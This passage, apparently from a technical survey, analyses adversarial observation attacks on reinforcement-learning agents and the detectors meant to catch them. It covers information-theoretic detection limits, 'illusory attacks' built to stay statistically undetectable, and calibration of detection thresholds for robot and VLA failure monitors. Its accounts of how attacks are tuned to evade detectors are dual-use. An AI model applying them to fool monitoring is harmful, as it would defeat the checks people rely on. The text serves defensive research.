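Suppose an episode has 200 steps and the attack contributes a divergence of 0.0001 at each. The total is 0.02, so the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$. A detector with a false positive rate of 5% can then catch at most 15% of attacked episodes. A sharper inequality, which Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, take from information theory, relates the false positive rate $a$ and the true positive rate $b$ directly:

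$$a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}\le D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

With $a=0.05$ and a divergence of 0.02, it limits $b$ to about 10.6%.

For a normally distributed sensor reading, a divergence of 0.0001 per step corresponds to shifting the average by only 1.4% of a standard deviation. If the attacker keeps this up for 20,000 steps, the total divergence reaches 2, and Pinsker's inequality no longer rules out perfect detection. To stay equally hidden in an episode 100 times as long, the attacker must make each shift ten times smaller. The shifts still add up to ten times as much, so the attacker gains from a longer episode, but far less than proportionally. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives an inverse-square-root rule, in which an adversary who learns optimally can reduce the smallest detectable drift in value to the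 order of $t_b^{-1/2}$, where $t_b$ is a length of time in the paper's model.

### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer and colleagues used this limit to design what they call illusory attacks. An illusory attack lowers the agent's expected reward as far as possible while keeping $D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ no higher than a chosen bound. If the bound is zero, they call the attack perfect. The agent's observations then have the same distribution as in a clean episode, so every detector's true positive rate equals its false positive rate.

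In the smallest example, each episode lasts one step. The world starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and each state calls for a different action. Without an attack, the agent earns 1 on average. An ordinary attacker always shows the agent the wrong state, which reduces the reward to 0. But the agent then observes state 1 with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3, and anyone who counted the observations over many episodes would notice the change.

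The perfect illusory attacker always shows state 2 when the world is in state 1, and shows state 1 half the time when the world is in state 2. The agent therefore observes state 1 with probability $\tfrac23\times\tfrac12=\tfrac13$, the same as without an attack. To stay hidden, the attacker has to let the agent earn 1/6.

Randomness also makes the deception harder to undo. An agent that realised it was facing the ordinary attacker could swap the two states back and recover its full reward. Under the illusory attack, an agent that observes state 2 can't tell which state it is in, even if it knows the attacker's method. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, 2025) develops this idea for attacks during training. The attacker randomly alters the agent's observations of how the world responds to its actions, so the agent learns little or nothing about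 how the world really works.

Franzmeyer and colleagues built perfect illusory attacks on simulated robots by exploiting symmetry. At the start of an episode, the attacker shows the agent a mirror image of its true position. From then on, the attacker runs a separate simulation from that false position, using the agent's actions, and shows the agent the result. The agent is in effect controlling the robot in the attacker's simulation, while its actual robot falls over. The attacker must be able to replace observations completely and must have an accurate model of the environment.

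They also trained attackers that stay within a budget. Estimating the KL divergence over whole episodes is difficult, so training penalises the squared gap between the observation shown and the one expected from the previous observation and action. The penalty's weight rises whenever the average gap over the last 50 steps is too large. Training took 10 to 20 hours on one graphics card, compared with 6 to 12 hours for the learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues.

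The detector in these tests learns the environment's normal dynamics from clean episodes and adds up deviations from them over time. Franzmeyer and colleagues set its threshold to give false alarms in 3% of clean episodes, then adjusted the illusory attacks to the detector's sensitivity. Each cell gives the agent's reward and the share of episodes flagged. The learned attacks have an $L_2$ budget of 0.2 per step, and the perfect attack has a budget of 1.

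| Task | No attack | Learned adversary | Illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 / 3.2% | −1,387 / 100% | −980 / 3.6% | −1,205 / 3.0% |
| CartPole | 500 / 3.2% | 9 / 100% | 11 / 3.7% | 30 / 3.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 / 3.1% | −1,644 / 100% | −241 / 0% | 6 / 2.9% |
| Hopper | 958 / 2.8% | −762 / 95.6% | −261 / 1.6% | 679 / 3.1% |

Across these columns, the same detector with the same threshold is nearly perfect against the learned adversary and useless against both kinds of illusory attack.

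The detector flagged 0% of the 1,000 attacked HalfCheetah episodes, but would have flagged about 30 of 1,000 clean ones. The attack must therefore produce unusually *low* scores, probably because its training rewards observations that follow the expected motion too closely. The learned illusory attacks defeat this detector, but they are detectable in principle. A detector that also flagged unusually regular episodes might catch them, although an attacker could respond by aiming for a typical score instead of the lowest one.

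Ten graduate students watched short clips of Pendulum and CartPole and marked those in which the system seemed different from the one in an introductory video. They marked 81% of clips with the learned adversary, 32% with an illusory attack and 34% of clean clips. The sample is small, and people might do better with more viewing time, since the CartPole clips lasted only ten frames.

The attacks also depend on what the agent can check. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent works out its reward from its observations, so an attacker who controls the observations also controls what the agent learns about its reward. If a robot had a second sensor that the attacker couldn't reach, such as a pressure switch in its foot, that sensor's readings would soon conflict with the illusion. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore recommend protecting the observation channels in hardware as well as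 building better detectors.

### An attack that learns from earlier frames

An attack can become harder to detect even when its objective doesn't include a detector. AAT, the learned attack from *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, trains a transformer to generate perturbations from recent gameplay. Its attention covers windows of 5, 10 and 20 steps, so each perturbation can build on earlier ones. A second network estimates how much a perturbation will reduce the agent's long-term reward, and steers the transformer towards the most damaging ones. The training loss also penalises the size of each perturbation. Once trained, AAT takes about 1.6 milliseconds per frame in Pong.

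The experiments also include a rival attack, PIA, which must keep the observations it produces close in distribution to normal ones, much as an illusory attack does. The table gives the score of a DQN agent whose weights the attacker knows, and the share of attacked observations that EPS-AD detected.

| Game (score without attack) | FGSM | PIA | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (19.8) | −20.3 / 83% | −17.2 / 44% | −21.0 / 45% |
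| Seaquest (2,385) | 17 / 87% | 24 / 49% | 18 / 43% |
| Qbert (17,891) | 165 / 79% | 99 / 44% | 51 / 47% |

AAT did about as much damage as FGSM, or more, but EPS-AD detected roughly half as many of AAT's observations as of FGSM's. The study's other detector showed a similar gap in all three games.

Both detectors examined each observation separately. Perturbations that build on one another might leave a pattern over time, but the experiment did not include a detector that could find it.

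### What evasion costs the attacker

A detector may still be worth having if avoiding it forces the attacker to do less damage. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen make this argument for INRD, since attacks adapted to evade it changed the agent's action less often as they became harder to detect. Franzmeyer and colleagues' one-step example also supports the argument, because to stay hidden, the attacker has to leave the agent a sixth of its reward.

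Their robot experiments allow a rough estimate of how much damage a detector prevents, assuming that an alarm stops all the damage in that episode. On Pendulum, the learned adversary lowers the agent's score by 1,198 points when there is no detector. With a detector, that attack does no damage, and the attacker's best choice at the same budget is the illusory attack, which lowers the score by 791 points and goes undetected 96% of the time. The expected damage is then 762 points, 36% less than without a detector. The same calculation gives reductions of 33% on HalfCheetah, 30% on Hopper and only 4% on CartPole. These figures somewhat overstate the detector's benefit, because an alarm near the end of an episode comes too late to prevent most of the harm.

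In CartPole, the agent has to balance a pole on a cart, and the episode ends when the pole falls. A few wrong moves are enough to make it fall, so an attacker who has to stay inconspicuous can still do almost as much damage as one who doesn't. A few wrong moves are also enough in driving. But in Pendulum and HalfCheetah, reward builds up over the whole episode, so an attacker has to keep interfering to keep it low.

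The difficulty of evading a detector also depends on how large a perturbation the attacker can make without it being noticed. On photographs, evading the detector of Metzen and colleagues required a 34% longer perturbation. This would be a real obstacle if the attacker were already at that limit, but the original perturbation in that experiment was so small that the attacker could easily enlarge it and still go unnoticed.

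The attacker's options also depend on how much the environment varies. An illusory attack has to show the agent something that could have happened without an attack. If every episode starts in the same state and each action always has the same result, only the true observation meets that condition, so a perfect illusory attack is impossible. The more the starting states and outcomes vary, the more false but plausible observations the attacker can choose from. On Hopper, the mirrored start reduced the reward only from 958 to 679, while on CartPole it left the agent with 30 points out of 500.

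An attack that is harder to detect is not necessarily weaker, so any loss of strength needs to be measured rather than assumed. The paper comparing AAT, PIA and FGSM attributes PIA's weaker results to the requirement to match normal observations. Yet on Qbert, PIA lowered the agent's score more than FGSM did, and EPS-AD detected PIA a little over half as often as FGSM. FGSM is not the most damaging attack available, so an attacker who switches to a better method can gain both strength and stealth. A trade-off between the two becomes visible only once the attacker has used up such improvements, and few published tests of detectors push the attack that far.

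## Why the detection threshold depends on the data

An engineer has to base a detection threshold on measurements of normal operation, which vary with the game or robot, the policy and the detector's own training. A threshold that works for one type of data may flag every clean observation of another, or miss every attack on it.

### Setting a threshold from clean runs

The simplest way to set the threshold is to record scores from clean runs and choose a percentile of them, such as the 95th for a false positive rate of 5%. This works for any distribution of scores, but the highest percentiles depend on very little data. Of 1,000 recorded scores, only ten lie above the 99th percentile and only one above the 99.9th.

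Another method counts standard deviations from the clean mean, as INRD, the curvature detector, does. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of clean observations lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. Other distributions have heavier tails, which means that extreme values are more common. For a double exponential distribution the figure is 1.4%. Chebyshev's inequality gives a limit that holds for every distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

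$$P\big(|s-\mu|\ge t\sigma\big)\le\frac{1}{t^2}.$$

With $t=3$, at most 11% of scores can lie three or more standard deviations from the mean, and some distributions reach that limit. For example, a score that equals 3 one time in 18, −3 one time in 18, and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of 1, so it lies three standard deviations from the mean one time in nine. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen avoid guessing the distribution by choosing $t$ so that the desired share of clean observations lies more than $t$ standard deviations from the mean, which amounts to taking a percentile of the distance from the mean.

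Conformal prediction also uses ranks, but it adds a guarantee that holds even for a small number of clean runs. The engineer sorts $n$ clean scores from smallest to largest and uses the one in position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the target false positive rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 clean episodes and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If a new clean episode comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks among the top five, which has a probability of 5%.

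The $n+1$ in the formula matters when there are few clean episodes. With 24 episodes and a target of 5%, the formula selects the highest score, which gives a false positive rate of 4%. An ordinary 95th percentile would select the 23rd-lowest score, which gives a rate of 8%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses the uncorrected percentile and therefore treats its error level as approximate. A target of 1% requires at least 99 clean episodes.

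The guarantee holds on average over the sets of clean episodes that an engineer might have collected. With 99 episodes and a target of 5%, about one set in forty gives a threshold with an actual false positive rate above 10%. With 999 episodes, the actual rate is usually within about 1.4 percentage points of the target.

### Whole episodes instead of single frames

The argument from ranks assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Frames within an episode are not exchangeable, because each frame closely resembles the one before it and an early mistake can make all later frames unusual. A thousand frames from one game therefore contain much less information than a thousand frames from a thousand games. If the correlation between scores is 0.95 from one frame to the next and shrinks by the same factor with each further frame,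 10,000 frames estimate the mean score only about as precisely as 256 independent ones.

Whole episodes are much closer to exchangeable than single frames are, if the same policy plays them under the same conditions. The engineer reduces each episode to one number, usually its highest score, and applies the conformal rule to those numbers. INRD instead calculates its mean, standard deviation and false positive rate from the frames of a clean run, so the false positive rate in another episode could be quite different.

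The false positive rate per frame is also a poor guide to how many episodes contain a false alarm. If the rate is 1% and clean episodes last 1,000 frames, almost every clean episode will contain a false alarm when the alarms occur independently, but at most one in five will when they come in runs of 50 frames.

Recent detectors for robots use whole episodes. Many of them monitor vision-language-action models (VLAs), policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They look for signs that the robot is about to fail at its task, not for attacks, but their designers face the same problem of choosing a threshold. *SAFE* (2025) calibrates its detector on successful episodes with functional conformal prediction, a version of the method for scores that change over time:

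1. Average the scores of successful episodes at each time step $t$ to get a normal profile $\mu_t$.
2. For each calibration episode, find the largest amount by which the score rises above this profile.
3. Apply the conformal rule to these amounts to get a margin $q$.
4. In use, raise an alarm as soon as $s_t>\mu_t+q$.

If the episodes are exchangeable, a new successful episode stays below the threshold throughout with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This guarantee holds exactly only if the first and third steps use different episodes.

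*FailureSpot* (2026) also uses a threshold that varies over time, because normal scores rise and fall during a task. Suppose a robot's score is normally 0.1 while it reaches for a cup and 0.4 while it grasps the cup. A fixed threshold has to be above 0.4, so it would miss a suspicious 0.3 during the reach. A varying threshold can catch it, but only if episodes proceed at a similar pace. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses a constant threshold because some of its tasks vary too much in length.

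### The number of readings and their units

Many detectors measure the difference between an observation and a prediction or reconstruction of it. If each of the $n$ numbers in an observation has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the $L_2$ length of the error vector is about $\sigma\sqrt n$. The table shows typical errors for three observations when $\sigma$ is 0.01 and the errors follow a normal distribution.

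| Observation | Numbers | $L_2$ error | Largest single error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one-legged robot | 11 | 0.03 | 0.019 |
| Humanoid robot | 376 | 0.19 | 0.031 |
| Four Atari frames | 28,224 | 1.68 | 0.042 |

An $L_2$ threshold of 0.1 would flag almost no clean Hopper observations but every clean observation from the other two. The largest single error, which Xiong and colleagues use as their score, grows much more slowly but still more than doubles between Hopper and Atari.

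Dividing the squared error by $n$ gives all three types of observation the same average score, but not the same spread. A threshold 10% above that average would flag about 36% of clean Hopper observations, 9% of clean Humanoid observations and practically no clean Atari frames. In real data, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar errors, so an image's score varies more than it would if the errors were independent. The calculation shows why a threshold chosen for one environment doesn't suit another, but it can't replace measurements from clean runs.

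The threshold also depends on the units of the readings. A robot's observation may combine joint angles in radians with speeds in metres per second. If a detector reacts to the largest error in the raw readings, its threshold depends mainly on the reading with the largest errors in normal operation. Converting one joint angle from radians to degrees makes its errors about 57 times as large, which could force the engineer to raise the threshold for every other reading as well.

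Engineers can avoid this by dividing each error by its normal standard deviation. The Mahalanobis distance goes further and also accounts for correlations between readings. Seligmann and colleagues apply it to the internal features $f$ of a VLA:

$$d^2=(f-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the features in the training data and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. Over the training data, the average of $d^2$ equals the number of features, whatever their units. The threshold on the distance therefore doesn't depend on the units, but it still depends on the number of features.

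### Natural variability

Two types of data can need different thresholds even when their scores have the same range. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) detects attacks on image classifiers by simplifying the image and checking whether the classifier's output changes. The simplifications, called squeezers, reduce the number of colour levels or smooth the image. As in visual foresight, the score is the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and it lies between 0 and 2. Here the two sets are the classifier's outputs before and after squeezing. With several squeezers, the detector uses the highest score.

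They set each threshold so that at most 5% of the clean calibration images exceeded it. The table shows results for the best combination of squeezers on each collection, with detection rates for attacks that fooled the classifier.

| Images | Threshold | Attacks detected | False positive rate on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
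| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The CIFAR-10 threshold, 1.14, is almost 400 times the MNIST threshold. A score of 1.14 means that squeezing has moved 57% of the probability from some classes to others, and about one clean CIFAR-10 photograph in twenty reaches that score. At the MNIST threshold, squeezing has moved only about 0.15% of the probability.

The combinations of squeezers differ, but the gap remains with a single squeezer. Replacing each pixel with the median of a two-by-two block required thresholds of 0.0029 on MNIST, 1.1296 on CIFAR-10 and 1.1472 on ImageNet. Handwritten digits are mostly pure black and white, so smoothing them changes little that the classifier relies on. Photographs contain fine detail, and the classifier is also less confident about them. Its average confidence was over 99% on MNIST, 92% on CIFAR-10 and 75% on ImageNet.

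On ImageNet, the false positive rate on new images was 3.3 percentage points above the 5% target. Xu and colleagues used about 450 clean images for calibration and another 450 for testing. With samples of this size, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.5 points, so the observed difference is unusual but possible. Selecting the squeezers with the highest detection rates may also have contributed, because a threshold that happens to be too low raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate.

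High natural variability gives an attacker more room to avoid detection. An earlier version of feature squeezing used a threshold of 0.3076 on MNIST, and an adaptive attack by He and colleagues defeated it every time. When Xu and colleagues ran the attack against the detector with the 0.0029 threshold, it succeeded 68% of the time. In both tests the attacker could change pixels without limit, and many of the resulting images were obviously altered. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference in success rates to the lower threshold and a different classifier, but a threshold as low as 0.0029 can't be used on photographs if the false positive rate has to stay near 5%.

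Variability can also change within an episode. Seligmann and colleagues compare the movements a robot planned a moment ago with those it plans now. They divide the difference by the robot's current speed, because a mismatch of a few millimetres matters more when the robot is placing a block than when swinging its arm across the table.

### Episode length

A longer episode has more chances to produce an extreme score. Suppose the scores at each step are independent and normally distributed, and the engineer wants 5% of clean episodes to cause a false alarm. The threshold must then be 3.3 standard deviations above the mean for episodes of 100 steps, 3.9 for 1,000 steps and 4.4 for 10,000 steps. If the engineer calibrates on 100-step episodes and then runs the detector on 1,000-step episodes, about 40% of clean episodes will cause a false alarm.

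Short episodes are the problem for AD3, which monitors sequences of actions. When it estimates $m$ probabilities from $n$ steps, chance alone produces an average divergence of about $m/(2n)$. For an agent with six actions, $m$ is 30, so the average is about 0.25 after 60 steps and 0.04 after 400. A threshold based on clean scores from step 400 onwards would therefore cause false alarms if the detector started at step 60.

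### New settings for each game, agent and detector

The published settings for AD3 show how much tuning one detector can need. Tekgul and colleagues used the same number of clean episodes throughout, but searched for the best values of the other settings separately for each combination of game and agent. The table shows the percentile of clean scores used as the threshold, the share of steps in a fixed window whose scores must exceed it, and the number of steps ignored at the start.

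| Game and agent | Percentile | Share of window | Steps ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 100 | 0.9 | 400 |
| Pong, A2C | 100 | 0.9 | 400 |
| Pong, PPO | 100 | 0.9 | 400 |
| Freeway, DQN | 95 | 0.8 | 400 |
| Freeway, A2C | 100 | 1.0 | 400 |
| Freeway, PPO | 90 | 0.9 | 200 |
| Breakout, DQN | 97 | 0.6 | 60 |
| Breakout, A2C | 100 | 0.8 | 60 |
| Breakout, PPO | 97 | 0.8 | 60 |

The same settings suited all three agents in Pong, but each agent in Freeway needed different ones, even though the game and the size of the observations were the same. The threshold therefore depends on how each policy plays as well as on the game. Even agents with identical settings can have different thresholds, because the detector computes the percentile from each agent's own clean episodes.

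The choice of percentile also affects what an engineer can infer about the false-alarm rate. At the 100th percentile, the threshold is the highest score in 24 clean episodes. If a new clean episode is exchangeable with these, the probability that its score ever exceeds the threshold is at most 4%. The false-alarm rate should be lower still, because an alarm requires the score to stay high for most of the window. At the 90th percentile, a tenth of the clean scores lie above the threshold. These could be brief peaks spread over all 24 episodes, which would cause no alarms, or come from two or three episodes that stayed above the threshold almost throughout.

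Xiong and colleagues found that the best threshold can change each time they train the detector, even for the same robot and policy. This is unsurprising because the score is the detector's own reconstruction error, and two networks trained on the same data will not make identical errors. A short automatic search can find a new threshold, but an engineer who retrains the detector and keeps the old threshold no longer knows the detector's error rates.

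### Changes after calibration

A threshold can become unreliable if conditions change after calibration, for example if a camera gets dirty, a joint wears, or someone updates the policy. Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold gives a false positive rate of 1%. If the average clean score rises by half a standard deviation, the rate increases to 3.4%, and if it rises by a full standard deviation, to 9%. A fall in the average score is harder to notice, because false alarms become rarer while the detector misses more attacks.

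Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, measured how well calibration carries over to new tasks. Their detector monitors the internal features of a VLA, and they look for thresholds $h$ that meet two targets together with high probability:

$$P\big(\text{FPR}(h)\le\alpha \ \text{ and }\ \text{TPR}_{\text{early}}(h)\ge\beta\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

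$\text{TPR}_{\text{early}}$ is the share of failures that the detector flags before they happen, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the targets, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of missing either target. Both targets held in every run where the method certified a threshold, compared with 57% to 71% of runs for earlier methods. On tasks not used for calibration, the false-alarm target held in only 40% to 86% of certified runs, compared with 0% to 21% for the earlier methods.

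An engineer can prepare for some changes by including them in the calibration data. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding episodes with extra objects, cluttered backgrounds and reworded instructions to the detector's training data, the calibration data, or both. The table shows F1 scores averaged over nine target false-alarm rates. $\pi_0$, $\pi_0$-FAST and OpenVLA are VLAs.

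| Policy | Flag every episode | SAFE | Varied calibration | Varied training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$, simulated | 0.527 | 0.713 | 0.737 | 0.752 | 0.753 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.831 | 0.859 | 0.863 | 0.869 | 0.873 |
| $\pi_0$, real robot | 0.732 | 0.409 | 0.448 | 0.584 | 0.541 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, real robot | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.753 | 0.811 | 0.805 |

Varied calibration changes only the threshold, not the score. It improved F1 in all four cases, but by at most 0.04. Varied training helped more, so a better threshold could not make up for a score that separated the episodes poorly. With $\pi_0$ on the real robot, none of the detectors matched the F1 of flagging every episode. That rule does well on F1 when failures are common, and its F1 of 0.732 implies that about 58% of these episodes failed.

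Calibrating on varied data can make attacks harder to detect. If the clean episodes include dim lighting and clutter, the threshold has to be high enough to let them pass, which also lets through attacks with similar scores. Recalibrating on recent data is also risky unless the engineer is sure that the data contain no attacks, because an attacker could raise the scores gradually and the threshold would rise with them.

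### Where attack examples enter unsupervised detectors

Even when a detector's score comes only from clean data, some of its performance may depend on attack examples used to choose its settings. The table shows how four detectors use these examples.

| Detector | Source of the score | Chosen using attacks | Chosen using clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD3 | Clean episodes | Percentile, window and starting period | Threshold value at that percentile |
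| Detector of Xiong and colleagues | Clean runs | Threshold | |
| Feature squeezing | The classifier's outputs | Combination of squeezers | Threshold for a 5% false positive rate |
| INRD | The policy's loss | | Threshold for a chosen false positive rate |

Tekgul and colleagues chose the AD3 settings with the highest F1 score. Xiong and colleagues first adjusted the threshold until the detector missed almost no attacks, then maximised F1. Xu and colleagues tried several combinations of squeezers and kept the one that detected the most attacks. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen instead fixed INRD's false positive rate before testing the method on attacks.

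Choosing a detector's settings by their test results makes the detector look better than it is, especially when there are few test episodes. A detector that catches 80% of attacked episodes in the long run has an 11% chance of catching all ten in a ten-episode test. If an engineer tries 20 settings that are each this good, and their results are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one catches all ten. Real settings give related results, so the effect is smaller, but AD3's figures come from ten episodes for each attack. It would be fairer to choose the settings on some attacks and measure performance on others.

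The tuning also favours the attacks the engineer has available. In Freeway, some attacks changed few of the PPO agent's actions, which may be why the search selected the 90th percentile there. An engineer with only clean episodes could choose between the 90th and 100th percentiles only by how many false alarms they would accept.

Clean data can limit false alarms but can't show how many attacks a detector will miss. The method of Podolinsky and colleagues limits both kinds of error, but it needs examples of failed episodes. Limiting missed attacks in a similar way would require attacked episodes, and the limit would apply only to attacks from the same source.

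### The cost of false alarms

The Atari agents of Lin and colleagues choose an action 15 times a second. With a false positive rate of 1% per decision, a detector would produce an average of nine false alarms a minute. If an attacker alters one observation in 1,000 and the detector catches 90% of them, 100,000 decisions would produce these counts:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
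| Attacked | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% with no drop in the detection rate. Even then, the detector would raise about 49 false alarms an hour.

Lowering the false positive rate usually means missing more attacks. To compare feature squeezing with MagNet, Xu and colleagues raised their thresholds to match MagNet's false positive rates. On MNIST, the rate fell from 4.0% to 0.4%, and the share of successful attacks detected fell from 98% to 79%. On CIFAR-10, the rate fell from 4.9% to 1.3%, and detection fell from 85% to 62%. Even a rate of 0.4% would give 3.6 false alarms a minute at 15 decisions a second.

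The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what happens after each one. The robots of Xiong and colleagues carry on after an alarm, so a rate of several per cent did them little harm. The same rate would make a system unusable if each alarm stopped a car or suspended a game.

In principle, an engineer could choose the threshold by weighing the two kinds of error. If a share $\pi_a$ of observations are attacked, a false alarm costs $C_F$ and a missed attack costs $C_M$, the cheapest rule is to raise an alarm when

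$$\frac{p_{\text{attack}}(s)}{p_{\text{clean}}(s)}>\frac{1-\pi_a}{\pi_a}\cdot\frac{C_F}{C_M}.$$

The detection rule is a likelihood-ratio test whose threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how common attacks are. If one observation in 1,000 is attacked and both errors are equally harmful, the score must be 999 times as likely under attack as on clean data to justify an alarm. If a missed attack is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, a ratio of about 1 is enough. But an adaptive attacker can change the distribution of scores under attack. That is a good reason to set the threshold by fixing a false positive rate on clean data instead, although someone still has to choose an acceptable rate.

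Combining evidence from several steps can reduce false alarms without raising the threshold. Seligmann and colleagues smooth their measure of inconsistent plans by adding 10% of each new value to 90% of the previous average. If the random variation at each step is independent, smoothing reduces its standard deviation by 77%. However, the smoothed score responds slowly, covering only 65% of a lasting jump after ten steps. Smoothing also helps less when successive errors are similar, as they often are in video.

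Very low false positive rates take a long time to verify. At 15 decisions a second, one false alarm an hour corresponds to a rate of about 0.002%. If a detector produces no false alarms in three hours of clean play, an engineer can be 95% confident that the true average is below one an hour, assuming false alarms occur independently. To show that the average is below one a day, the engineer would need three days of clean play without a false alarm, and would have to repeat the test after retraining the policy or the detector.
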